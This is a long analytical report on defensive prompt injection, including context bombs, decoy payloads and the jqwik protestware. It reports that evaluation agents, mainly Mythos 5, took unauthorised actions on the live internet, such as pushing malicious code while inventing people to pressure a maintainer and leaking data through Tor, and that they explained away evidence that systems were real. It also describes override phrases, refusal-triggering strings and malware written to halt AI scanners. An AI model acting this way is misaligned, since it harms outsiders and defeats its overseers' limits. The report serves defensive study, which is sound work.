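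None of the victims identified Anthropic. The two that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.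 The maintainer had no comparable way to discover that the contributor was part of a government test.

#### What a counterstrike would have hit

No defender in these cases is known to have used a payload against the agents, but the reports suggest where a counterstrike command could have run.

| Operator | Who was affected | How the operator came to light | Where the injected command could have run |
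|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and a user of another service | OpenAI and Hugging Face matched credentials, a server name and an account | Hugging Face's own machines, the Modal customer's container or OpenAI's sandbox |
| Anthropic | Three organisations in the first report, users of the booby-trapped package, and victims of the January incident | Anthropic searched its own records | The machines that ran the exercises |
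| AISI | An open-source maintainer and other GitHub users | AISI's monitoring noticed unusual outgoing traffic | A virtual machine in AISI's research environment |

In the Hugging Face case, the company would have gained nothing from a shell on its own machine. A shell from OpenAI's sandbox would probably have failed, because network controls blocked direct outbound connections and the agents had to relay their requests through the package server. The Modal customer's container was therefore the most likely place for a counterstrike to succeed. It hosted CyberGym, a set of hacking exercises, so a defender who broke in might have mistaken the container's owner for the attacker.

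Hugging Face recovered some of the agent's logs from the container during its response and used them to reconstruct the attack. This is the best argument from these incidents for accessing the machine an agent works from. But the logs only showed what the agent had done, and Hugging Face had to compare records with OpenAI later to establish who was running it.

A halting payload would have been safer for the container's owner, but it might not have worked. OpenAI and Anthropic ran these exercises without the classifiers that protect their public products, and Tracebit's original context bombs rely on such classifiers. AISI had switched off only the classifiers for cybersecurity, so text about biology might still have stopped its agents.

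#### Telling the agent the truth

Anthropic's follow-up investigation suggests a much gentler kind of planted text. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faulty set-up, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew much of that explanation and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and were reckless in pursuing the task.

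To test this, its researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs and edited what the models could see. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 mostly carried on even when there were clearer signs that the system was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

A company could try to supply that evidence with a notice on its systems that names the owner and states that the system is live and not part of any exercise. This would be a defensive prompt injection under the broad definition. It would barely hinder a benign agent, and a hired tester could tell the agent that the client had given permission.

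Such a notice would do little against a criminal, who can tell the agent to ignore it. Stray evaluation agents might ignore it too, because people who design exercises can write realistic notices and Mythos 5 was good at explaining such things away. The evidence is also thin. It comes from replays of a few runs, and nobody has published a test of such notices on live systems.

### Coordinating tests with defenders

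A simpler option for hired testers is to tell the client's security team about the test in advance. The team can then replace each payload with an ordinary fake value during the test. Tracebit, for instance, makes context bombs opt-in. The decoys would still raise alerts, so the test would still show whether anybody responds.

Advance notice makes the test less realistic, because staff who expect an attack watch more closely. Companies can limit this by telling only the one or two people who control the decoys. While the payloads are off, though, a real intruder won't encounter them either. The test also doesn't show what the payloads would have done, unless the tester runs a second pass with them switched on. Two passes give the client both a list of flaws and a measure of the defence, but cost more.

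A test identifier lets the defences stay on during an authorised test. The tester's agent attaches an agreed code to its requests, and the decoy withholds the payload from any request that carries the code. The code has to be secret or signed, or attackers could copy it. Like a signature, it helps only with payloads that a server sends on request. It also makes the test less realistic, because security staff who can see the code will know which alerts to ignore.

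A third option is to give the tester a separate account and configure the vault to withhold the payload from that account. Amazon's cloud platform can do this because it identifies the account making each request. But a successful test rarely stays in one account. Several of the attack paths in Tracebit's experiment involved taking over another identity, after which the vault would treat the tester's agent as that identity and return the payload. If the vault refused one secret out of twenty, the tester could also work out which one is the decoy.

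All of these arrangements assume that the tester is attacking the right company. Testing services check that customers own the targets they submit, but the checks can fail. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that the researcher Richard Fan found a way to make AWS Security Agent, Amazon's automated penetration tester, test public domains that its user did not own. The owner of such a domain would have had no notice and no code to recognise, and a payload there would have acted on an agent that wrongly treated the test as authorised.

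Operators of evaluation agents can't warn the owners of outside systems in advance, because they don't know their agents will reach those systems. An identifier would not reliably stay attached to the agents' traffic either, since OpenAI's agents worked through a stranger's container and AISI's used Tor. The operators therefore have to take the precautions themselves. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone online if their instructions had stated which systems were part of the exercise. OpenAI at first cut off all outgoing connections from the affected research systems, and AISI now requires a specific justification for giving an agent internet access.

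These limits also make an exercise less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and an agent that can't download tools may look less dangerous than it is. AISI is therefore building finer network controls, meant to let an agent fetch what it needs without acting on outsiders.

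## Coding and browsing assistants that read the payload

Most people use AI agents for tasks such as repairing a program or summarising a web page, not for testing anyone's security. A coding agent may need to read configuration files, stored passwords, error messages and test output to do its job. A browsing assistant reads the page its user asked for, often including text that the browser doesn't display.

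### From a backup fault to a refusal

A developer might ask a coding agent to find out why the nightly backup keeps failing. The agent opens the backup script, sees that it logs in with a password from the company's vault, and lists the names of the vault's secrets. Three look plausible, so it requests their values. One is a decoy containing a passage about dangerous biology. The harness passes the values to the model, and the provider's classifier blocks the reply.

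The developer probably sees a message about policy. clawdbytes' *Claude Code's Phantom Policy Blocks Are Frustrating Developers* (2026) describes a user who wanted help with Firefox settings and asked to see a script's help text. Claude Code replied that it couldn't respond because the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy, and suggested editing the request or starting a new session. This was apparently a false alarm with no planted text involved, but a context bomb could well produce the same message. The message doesn't identify the file or passage that caused the block.

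The developer asked about backups and has no reason to suspect the vault, so the block looks like another false alarm. Telling the agent to continue will probably fail, and a new session with the same request may well lead it back to the same three secrets. The security team has an alert showing that somebody read the decoy. Once the security team and the developer talk, the developer can name the one secret the agent needs.

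### A testing library with an order for agents

The best-documented case of planted text reaching ordinary coding agents did not involve intruders. It involved jqwik, a free library for testing Java programs. Users state a property that their code should always have, and jqwik generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. On 25 May 2026 its maintainer, Johannes Link, released version 1.10.0 on Maven Central, the main public repository of Java code. The release added seven lines to the part of jqwik that runs the tests (*protestware for coding agents*, 2026).

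Those lines made jqwik print an order to delete all jqwik tests and code, beginning with the usual phrase telling an agent to ignore earlier instructions. Then jqwik printed a control code that erases the current line, so on a terminal the order vanished before anyone could read it. But a coding agent's harness usually captures the output as raw text, where the control code has no effect and the order stays legible. An agent asked to fix a failing build runs the tests first, so it would read the order while changing tests was part of its job.

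Link considers generative AI unethical and believes that a project is entitled to oppose it. Ars Technica's *Fed up with vibe coders, dev sneaks data-nuking prompt injection* summarises an essay in which Link lists harms to education, creativity, democracy and the environment. In the discussion after the release, Link called the printed line "openly communicated resistance".

Accounts differ on how openly Link disclosed the printed order. *protestware for coding agents* quotes release notes that strongly discourage using the new version with coding agents. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) reports that the original notes didn't mention the hidden behaviour, and Ars Technica reports that Link added the full wording of the order only after a complaint. All three could be right if the original notes gave a general warning against using coding agents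 but left out the printed order.

The complaint came from Ramon Batllet, a Java developer. Dependabot, a service that proposes updates to the libraries a project uses, had moved Batllet's project to the new version. Two days after the release, Batllet noticed the order in the captured output of a test run, decompiled the library to confirm where the text came from, and raised it publicly with the project. Batllet accepted that a maintainer may exclude AI agents, but objected to a destructive order that had no opt-out and would harm the person whose work the agent deleted. Batllet suggested documenting the line, adding a setting to turn it off, or replacing it with a harmless instruction that would test agents equally well.

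Security scanners had little chance of catching the change first. They look for things like network connections, changes to files and disguised code, but jqwik only printed 68 characters of plain English. The release also came from the real maintainer through the normal process, so it would have passed checks on its origin.

#### Did any agent obey?

Batllet was using Claude Code with Opus 4.7. The agent flagged the instruction on the first test run, did not follow it, and traced it to the library. It also saved a note so that later sessions on the project would recognise the instruction.

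Snyk, which sells software security tools, wrote a week after the release that the injection had mostly failed, based on reports so far. But the Executive Brief's *Jqwik's May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests* claims that developers reported agents deleting their tests. Its only evidence is the titles of complaints to the project, one of which alleges that malware destroyed months of work. It also reports that Link found one complaint suspiciously neat, implying that a language model wrote it. None of these accounts includes a log or a repository that shows a deletion. Agents may still have deleted tests, because a developer who found tests missing might blame the agent and never learn about the printed line.

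The Executive Brief reports Link's argument that the order was meant to remove only what agents had added. But the order told agents to delete *all* jqwik tests, including many that people had written by hand. Developers can restore files they have committed to version control, but not uncommitted work. If the agent's task was to make a failing build pass, deleting the tests might even look like success.

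Link wanted to deter every coding agent, so running the tests was the only trigger condition. In the formula for expected harm, *r*, the chance that a session reads the payload, is therefore close to 1 for any agent that used the new version. The case shows how planted text can reach a harmless agent's input through a routine update, but not how often a payload in a decoy would reach an unintended reader.

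Link soon released version 1.10.1, which tells AI agents that they must not use the library and should ignore the results of jqwik's tests. That removes the risk of deleted files, but an agent that obeyed would disregard failing tests and might report broken code as finished. Batllet removed jqwik from the project, and a maintainer of pgjdbc, which connects Java programs to PostgreSQL databases, planned to look for an alternative. Link told Ars Technica of threats "from many sides" and declined to comment further before consulting a lawyer.

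#### Hiding the text from people

Both jqwik and Mantis hid their text from people. Link's stated reason was "to not disturb the reading experience for human readers", and Pasquini and colleagues gave a similar one for Mantis. Hiding the text spares people a confusing message but also makes it harder for them to work out why their agent misbehaved.

If an agent had followed jqwik's instruction and deleted a test, the developer would naturally rerun the tests in a terminal, where the instruction would disappear from the screen. The developer would find it only by reading the agent's log, or by saving the output to a file and searching it.

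An agent's operator would have an even harder time inspecting the payload with Mantis than with jqwik. Anyone who suspected jqwik could quickly check its public source code, where the method that prints the order is named `printMessageForCodingAgents`. Mantis keeps its payload on the defender's side, so a developer who wanted to see the text again would have to repeat the exploit and capture the raw reply.

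TechSpot reports that HD Moore, chief executive of the security company runZero, said the jqwik change "just seems mean", partly because it hid the message from the terminal. Version 1.10.1 shows its message unless the user chooses to hide it. Showing the message suits Link's purpose better, since a warning can't deter people who never see it. A defender can't easily do the same, because a visible payload would also alert an intruder who was watching the agent. But the defender can keep a timestamped copy of every payload sent, to answer any operator who asks about it.

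### Why a halted session stays halted

A context bomb only has to be in the model's input to do harm, while a planted command does harm only if the model acts on it. When a classifier intervenes on Claude 4 or a later model, the API ends the response and gives "refusal" as the reason. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says developers must then reset the conversation, by clearing it or by removing or rewording the part that caused the refusal, or the refusals will continue.

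If the harness drops only the last tool result, the backup developer's agent loses the three secrets but keeps what it learned from the script, whereas clearing the whole conversation loses all its progress. After dropping only the tool result, the agent may request the same secrets again unless the harness also instructs it not to.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, sending a blocked request to another Claude model usually produces an answer, and developers can automate this. A developer who does so might never notice the payload. An intruder can use the same setting, so it could also weaken context bombs against their intended targets. The fallback won't always work for either of them, because several current models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, have their own classifiers.

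An unattended agent can halt without anyone noticing. Anthropic's interface reports a refusal as a successful response, so monitoring that only counts errors will miss it. Olejnik points out in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that an auditing agent stopped this way runs no tools and collects no evidence, yet its record can look as if it finished normally. A company that has an agent check its access settings every night could go weeks without a real check.

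#### Anthropic's test string

Anthropic published a fixed string of characters that made its models refuse, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. Until spring 2026, anyone could use the string to halt Claude without writing about a forbidden subject, because it worked wherever Claude read it, including in documents and tool results.

People soon began planting the string. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a March blog post written in the voice of an AI agent, describes how somebody put it on the agent's Wikipedia talk page. A scheduled program fetched that page regularly, and each fetch ended the session. Anyone with a Wikipedia account can edit a talk page, so the person who stopped the agent didn't need access to its software or a website of their own.

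The post *Blocking Claude* describes a blogger who was receiving a lot of machine-written spam and added the string to every page of the blog. In the blogger's tests, the string worked only when it was formatted as code. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching a new one, so a browsing assistant might summarise a page for one user and stop on the same page for another, depending on when the copy was made. The blogger was targeting spammers, but a reader who asked Claude to summarise a post would have lost the session too.

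Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists worse situations. If an application stores a conversation and replays it each time, a single copy of the string blocks every later request until somebody deletes it. In a shared chat, one participant can stop the assistant for everyone.

Anthropic had disabled the string's effect by May 2026, according to Frichette. Some developers had already protected themselves. A coding session published on Traces shows that Clawdbot, a personal AI assistant, removed the string as a precaution. These fixes were possible because the string never varied and had no other use. Neither would stop a context bomb, because it can use any wording about a forbidden subject, and Anthropic can't disable its response to subjects such as dangerous biology.

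Malware authors have found the same weakness. The Executive Brief summarises a report by the security company Socket on malicious Python packages whose code opened with a long comment about building nuclear weapons. The comment seems designed to make an AI scanner refuse before it reached the harmful code. A developer whose assistant stops while reviewing a new library can't tell from the refusal whether the cause is a false alarm, a defender's payload or malware. Restarting the review without that file is sensible in the first two cases but dangerous if the file contains malware.

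#### Can a refusal affect the account?

*Handle streaming refusals* explains how to recover a session but doesn't say whether refusals count against the account. There is a hint in *Latest upgrade / Request blocked by Anthropic / Linux 3.4.20*, a May 2026 complaint on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI assistants. A user running Opus 4.6 kept seeing a notice that Anthropic had blocked a request under its usage policy. The notice's technical details listed a "cyber_policy_review" as the required action. That could mean that Anthropic reviews such accounts, or only that the user can apply for permission to do security work. The complaint doesn't show that a refusal led to a penalty.

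The risk probably depends on how often the refusals recur. One block on a developer's account would be unremarkable, since Anthropic warns that legitimate cybersecurity and life sciences work can trigger its classifiers. But a decoy in a vault that hundreds of developers' agents use could cause repeated refusals about biology at, say, an accounting firm. Anyone who looked at the requests would find the same passage in each, which should point to the decoy, but an automatic limit might take effect before anyone looked. Anthropic asks users to report requests that it blocks wrongly. A company that plants context bombs could also tell its provider in advance, though Anthropic's guidance on refusals describes no procedure for that.

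### How often current assistants obey planted text

The evidence on Claude Code's response to jqwik is a single session in which a crude order appeared without context in a test log. Other tests from 2026 show that assistants still follow planted instructions that look more natural.

*A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (rulestack, November 2026) reports tests by Forever Security. A web page can save a file into a user's downloads folder without a click, and the testers gave the file a name that coding agents recognise as standing instructions from their users. OpenAI's Codex obeyed the planted file in more than 90% of attempts, and Claude Code in about half. These rates are high partly because the text arrived through a channel meant for real instructions, so an agent has less reason to distrust it than a stray sentence in a log.

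In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code running Opus 5 and put the success rate at 80% (Willison 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). The attack worked against auto mode, which lets Claude Code act without asking for approval each time and which Anthropic had recently made the default. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the user had only asked for a summary of a web page. The planted text led the agent through a series of ordinary-looking steps, one of which ran the harmful code as a side effect. Rehberger recommends running coding agents in a sandbox with limited network access, because that protection still works when the model is fooled.

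These tests were designed to find an attack that works, so they don't show how often assistants obey the average planted text. But a defender building a counterstrike also wants a method that works, and Mantis hid its harmful command in a downloaded script much as Rehberger hid the harmful step. The 80% rate is therefore probably a better guide to how often a well-made counterstrike would succeed than Claude Code's easy refusal to delete jqwik tests.

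Evidence from outside the laboratory is much weaker. In *Prompt Injection Experiment*, a website owner hid three instructions in a page, each telling AI agents to contact a certain address, identify the instruction they were following and give their name. Of the 48 outside requests logged, 11 identified an instruction, and none of those gave a real name. Even these 11 requests may not have come from AI agents following the instructions, because a program that collects every address in a page could send the same request without using a language model.

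A low rate of obedience can still matter when an agent reads the same text repeatedly. If an agent obeys with probability *a* each time, and the readings are independent, the chance that it obeys at least once in *m* readings is

1 − (1 − a)ᵐ

An agent repairing a difficult build might run the tests 30 times. If it obeyed jqwik's instruction to delete once in 100 readings, and the readings were independent, the chance of at least one deletion would be 26%. In practice they aren't independent, because once an agent has recognised the text, its own warning is in the log, and Claude Code's saved note would carry that warning into later sessions.

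#### Why resistance helps less against refusals

Planted commands should do less harm as models get better at resisting them. A resistant model can read the text, report it to the user and carry on with its task, as Claude Code did with jqwik. This should also protect agents from Tracebit's forged order to stop, which works only if the agent obeys it.

A context bomb that triggers a provider's classifier can end the session even if the model would have recognised the passage as planted and ignored it, because the classifier reacts to the subject of the text. If Link had printed a paragraph about dangerous biology instead of an order to delete tests, Batllet might have seen only a policy notice, with no explanation from the agent and no sign that the library was the cause.

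Better models do help with refusals that come from the model itself, which Anthropic lists separately from those its classifiers cause. A model with better judgement can distinguish a developer's question about backups from a question about biology.

Providers could also design classifiers to give less weight to a passage in a tool result than to a request from the user. Harmless agents would then lose fewer sessions to context bombs, but so would intruders' agents, which read the passage in the same way. Providers also have good reason to be cautious, since a user who wanted forbidden help could put the request in a file and ask the agent to read it.

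## Payloads in public web pages and software

A decoy in a company's vault affects only the agents that get into the vault, but text on a public web page or in a free software library can reach anyone's agent, as the jqwik release did. Whoever planted the text can't know whose agents it will reach. It may also affect agents that never read it, because if hostile text becomes common, developers will build agents that trust less of what they read, and those agents will ignore some honest pages and warnings.

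### How much planted text there is

In April 2026 Google reported a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers first searched for familiar phrases, such as "if you are an AI". They then used Google's Gemini model to classify each match as fitting the page around it or out of place, and people reviewed the results. They needed the extra steps because most of the phrase matches were in harmless research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

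Some of the genuine cases were pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Other site owners asked for useful context in AI summaries, or told assistants to recommend their business over others. Others tried to keep AI agents out. Many of these asked agents not to crawl the site, but one lured them to a tarpit, a second page that streams text without end. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* adds that some sites told agents their content was dangerous and sensitive, which resembles a crude context bomb.

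Google counted only attempts to steal data or destroy files as malicious, and these rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the rise could be a few pages or thousands. It also doesn't show whether text meant to deter agents became more common. Most of the malicious cases looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

The security company Forcepoint found more ambitious attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. One page contained a complete PayPal transaction with instructions for agents that can make payments. Forcepoint thought that templates shared across several domains suggested organised tooling, but neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

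Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) provide the best counts, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), for 3,963 phrases. They checked the 27,860 matches by grouping and manual review, and found 12,075 real prompt injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, which is about eight pages in a million and one host in 87,000.

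The researchers then queried Censys and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet, for the same kind of text. This brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The additional cases help show what planted text looks like, but not how common it is, because the researchers searched for them specifically.

About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. Most of these used an invented field called X-AI. Like the SSH banner in Heckel's experiment, a header arrives before anything else. Other injections were in comments, in data meant for search engines, or in the page itself, where owners often hid them with tiny type, text the same colour as the background, or another element placed on top. In total, 87% of the injections were invisible to a person using a browser.

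Much of this text stays online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked for copies of the Common Crawl pages from a year earlier, and 66% of those they found already contained an injection.

All these figures are lower limits. Common Crawl omits pages behind logins, and a site may show planted text only to visitors it identifies as AI agents. The phrase list also favours English and direct commands. It would probably miss a context bomb that consisted only of a passage about dangerous biology, because the passage would contain no command.

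### Deterring crawlers and stopping intruders

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 15,387 injections by aim. Many had more than one aim, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the reader | 8,894 | 1,864 | An order to return random numbers |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | 1,795 | A ban on reusing personal or copyrighted material |
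| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | A request that any AI include a certain word in its reply |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | An order to drop earlier instructions and do something else |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 139 | A demand for a positive review |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | A request to reveal secrets |

The researchers class data protection (27% of the injections) and bot identification (20%) as defensive. Because the labels overlap, the combined defensive share is between 27% and 47%.

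The true share may be higher, since the researchers class disruption as offensive even when its purpose looks protective. For example, an owner who tells a scraper to return random numbers may well be trying to protect the site's data. The host counts in the table imply that at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts carried both disruptive and data-protection text. But half of the hosts shared one template, an order to repeat a fixed string indefinitely, so a single operator or product may account for much of this overlap.

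This text mainly targets crawlers and scrapers, programs that collect public pages in bulk, often for use in AI systems. Almost none of it is meant to stop a break-in. Site owners can state their wishes in a file called robots.txt, but AI agents don't consistently follow it. The nearest thing to a decoy for intruders is a group of 598 injections on 18 hosts meant to make an agent reveal itself, for example by contacting an outside address.

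A vault decoy is meant to affect only intruders, so any effect on a developer's agent that reads it is an accident. On a public page, a browsing assistant that opens an article at its user's request looks much like a scraper, and the owner may want to turn both away. Evidence from public pages is therefore of little use for estimating how often vault decoys affect the wrong agent. It is more useful for showing what happens when many owners write hostile text for AI readers.

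### Tasks that fail

The most direct damage occurs when a task goes wrong because the agent followed the injected text. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 real pages, each containing a distinct injection. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, the page's code, the server's full reply including headers, and a structured snapshot of what a browser displays.

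The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small open models did so in 4.2% of runs and closed commercial models in 0.6%. Plain text was the riskiest form because converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden. The risk was especially high for small models, which followed the planted text in 8% of those runs. Headers appeared only in the server's full reply, where models followed the planted text in 0.2% of runs, partly because about a quarter of those inputs were too long for the model to process.

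Multiplying 1.6% by eight pages in a million gives about one affected summary for every eight million pages read. An assistant that read 100 random pages a day would take more than 200 years to read that many. Real assistants don't read random pages, though, and injections were more common on job listings and shopping sites than on banking sites. The most popular sites had relatively few.

The calculation covers only summaries and excludes context bombs. An agent with tools could do more harm by following the same text, and Rehberger's attack on Claude Code shows that a carefully written page can succeed far more often than the crude strings on most websites. For now, the text that researchers can find on public pages probably spoils very few tasks. Khodayari and colleagues describe its effect as friction and disruption more than control.

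### Filters that block honest pages

Planted text can also do damage through the defences developers build against it. One is a guard model, a separate model that inspects each page while the agent works and raises an alarm if it detects an injection. A false alarm on a harmless page can interrupt the task, as a payload would.

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a new guard with two versions of an earlier one, WebAgentGuard. Each guard ran alongside a web agent on WebArena, a benchmark of about 800 routine tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and similar services. The paper also tests the guards on a separate set of pages, half of which contain attacks. The last column of the table is calculated from the accuracy and recall reported for that set.

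| Guard | Harmless WebArena steps flagged | WebArena tasks lost | Harmless pages flagged in the separate set |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard, smaller | 7.2% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| WebAgentGuard, larger | 13.1% | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| WARD, smaller | 0.26% | 0.37% | 0.9% |
| WARD, larger | 0.25% | 0.25% | 1.3% |

WARD did much better on WebArena, but its developers ran the comparison. The larger WebAgentGuard wrongly flagged ten times as many cases in one test as in the other, so a false-positive rate on one collection of pages does not reliably predict the rate on another. General-purpose models can also have high false-positive rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a detector, flagged about one in six harmless pages in the separate set.

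Even a good guard would mostly raise false alarms on the open web. Suppose an agent reads a million pages, one per step. A guard with a 0.25% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 2,500 pages, while only about eight would contain an injection of the kind that Khodayari and colleagues counted. If such injections became a thousand times as common, about 8,000 pages would contain one and most alarms would be correct, but the guard would still block about as many pages without injections.

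Defensive payloads therefore add to false alarms mainly by leading developers to install guards or make them stricter. No published study has measured that effect. Developers would face much of this pressure even without defenders, because criminals also plant text, but defenders do contribute examples. In WARD's training data, text that makes an agent fail at its user's task counts as an attack, and a tarpit on a public page would fit that description.

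A simple filter that blocked every host on which Khodayari and colleagues found a suspicious phrase in Common Crawl would have blocked 999 hosts, 714 of which had no confirmed injection. Many of the false matches are pages that explain prompt injection, so the filter would hide advice on the subject from people looking for it.

### Warnings that agents learn to ignore

Some messages to AI readers are benign. Some site owners in Google's scan wanted assistants to tell people to check the facts for themselves. A software project's documentation may warn that a script deletes a live database. An agent should take that warning into account even though it comes from material it is reading and not from its user.

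Developers train models to resist instructions in the documents they read. A well-trained model can, in principle, ignore a document's instructions and still use its information about a script. But a warning such as "do not run this on a live system" looks like an instruction, and a model trained to ignore instructions too broadly might discard it.

No published test appears to have measured whether training agents to resist defensive injections makes them ignore genuine warnings. Defenders could make this more likely with decoys such as Tracebit's fake penetration-test report, which labelled real targets as canaries. A developer whose testing agent had fallen for the report might train it to doubt such documents, and the agent could then doubt a client's genuine list of systems that testers must leave alone. Mythos 5 tended to explain away signs that a system was real, which shows that an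 agent can discount true information without such training. A test would therefore have to measure how often agents heed warnings both before and after the training.

### Malicious text that passes as protection

Some protective and hostile instructions are nearly identical. A site owner who wants to count visiting AI agents may tell them to contact an outside address, and an attacker can use the same instruction to find agents that obey strangers. A reader of either page would see only an instruction and an address. Forcepoint found a widely distributed payload that may have been an attacker's test before stronger attacks.

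Khodayari and colleagues also found 157 injections that resembled commands, including orders to delete databases or files. Whoever wrote them could call them a deterrent to scrapers, just as jqwik's maintainer called the printed order a form of resistance. That defence is hard to disprove because the writer's intention isn't visible in the text.

At present, planted text in a software package is a useful warning sign. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026), written for the security company JFrog, recommends that scanners treat any attempt to manipulate them as evidence about the file. If honest maintainers start planting text against coding agents or scrapers, a scanner that follows this advice will flag their packages too. Making the scanner more lenient to avoid this would help malicious packages with similar text evade detection.

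Loss of trust in packages and documentation is the least documented of these effects. Batllet's decision to drop jqwik is one case. A company that stopped its agents from reading documentation or test output would lose much of their usefulness. But malware also drives distrust, and would do so even if no defender planted anything. Koi found a malicious npm package that posed as a popular code-checking tool and contained a line assuring readers that its code was legitimate. It was downloaded about 17,000 times over two years.

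### Malware written for AI analysts

Attackers have used planted text against defenders' tools since at least June 2025, when Check Point's *In the Wild* (2025) described a sample that its author apparently named Skynet. The sample contained a message instructing any AI model that read its code to forget its instructions and report no malware. Check Point gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the message.

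Later malware tried to prevent a verdict instead of falsifying one. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a program for stealing data from Macs that the researchers link to North Korean activity. The program contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired credentials, full disks and failed operations. They imitate the format that analysis software uses, so that an AI analyst might conclude that its session was failing and stop. SentinelLABS examined the program's code but doesn't report whether the messages worked against any model.

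A third method is to trigger the model's guardrails. The Python packages that opened with a comment about nuclear weapons came from a campaign called Hades, which included 37 malicious files in 19 packages, according to SC Media. A technical description quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) explains that the computer skips the comment when it runs the program, but a scanner that passes the start of the file to a language model includes it. Conventional detection methods, such as matching known patterns or watching what the program does, still work.

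JFrog tested the method on a related sample in June 2026. The file began with text about classified weapons documents, followed by concealed malicious code. Cohen's team gave the same file to several models through chat windows, programming interfaces, a coding agent and a local installation:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude | Guardrail blocked the analysis in every setting |
| Gemini | Guardrail blocked it through the programming interface, but not in the chatbot |
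| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen | Read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malicious code |

In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the suspicious code before the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal. The test covered only one file, and providers have probably changed their guardrails since, but the result shows how forbidden text can stop a defender's own model from analyzing malicious code. An automated scanner that treats a missing answer as a clean result would then let the malicious package through.

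Cohen recommends counting a model's refusal as no result and sending the file to a conventional scanner, an isolated test machine or a person. The package he describes was supposed to contain only type definitions, which describe data and never need to run, yet it ran a program during installation. A simple rule could have caught that without a language model.

#### Could attackers reuse defenders' strings?

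Tracebit credits malware authors with the idea behind context bombs, and it publishes its latest strings on GitHub for anyone to use. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of malware that contains any of these strings.

The closest case involves an Anthropic test string that the company has since disabled. According to SentinelLABS, leaked code from the Shai-Hulud malware contained the string to stop Claude Code from analysing the malware.

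Someone could block a legitimate assistant by pasting a published string where outsiders can write, such as in a comment on a software project or a customer support request. Any maintainer's or support worker's assistant that uses the affected model could then stop when it reads the string. An intruder could also put the string in a file name or in the name a program gives when it connects to a server. Security systems copy such names into their logs, so an agent investigating for the security team might halt when it reads them. Nobody has documented this second attack, though it would work the same way as the JFrog sample.

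Publication gives attackers only limited help. The subjects that trigger guardrails are easy to guess, and Tracebit points to public collections of sensitive prompts from NVIDIA and the testing company Promptfoo. Tracebit's contribution was to find short strings that still worked after an agent had read tens of thousands of tokens, which would be useful against an agent in the middle of a long investigation. A scanner that reads one file at a time is an easier target, and the JFrog sample did not use Tracebit's refinements.

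Attackers can also evade AI code review without using forbidden text. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* found that AI code review detected only 12–18% of malicious files larger than 3 megabytes, regardless of their comments, because ordinary library code hid the harmful lines. Socket reports an npm package that combined this method with prompt injection and comments meant to trigger guardrails.

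Publishing the strings also lets both developers of analysis tools and intruders remove them before a model reads a file. A reader commenting on Schneier's post about Tracebit predicted that attackers would find the cause in their logs and add filters, making the technique short-lived. If so, context bombs would soon stop working against careful intruders but could still halt harmless agents whose operators had never heard of them.

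### Why the damage may stay small

Prompt injections were on public web pages long before Tracebit announced context bombs in July 2026. Most of the pages that Khodayari and colleagues traced back a year already contained them in October 2024. Defenders who plant such text aren't responsible for what was already there, but that doesn't justify adding more, particularly when the current rate is so low that a modest number of new sites could multiply it.

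Many defensive payloads aren't public. Tracebit's context bombs sit in decoy secrets inside a customer's cloud account, so search engine crawlers and the public's browsing assistants can't read them. They also don't pollute documentation and shouldn't trigger web filters. Most of the routes to wider damage therefore don't apply here, although the decoys can still harm the company's own agents and testers, and the owners of hijacked machines.

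However, thieves sometimes publish the private text they steal, as happened when the Nx malware put victims' data in public repositories. If a stolen file contained a context bomb, an agent helping to clean up the leak could read it.

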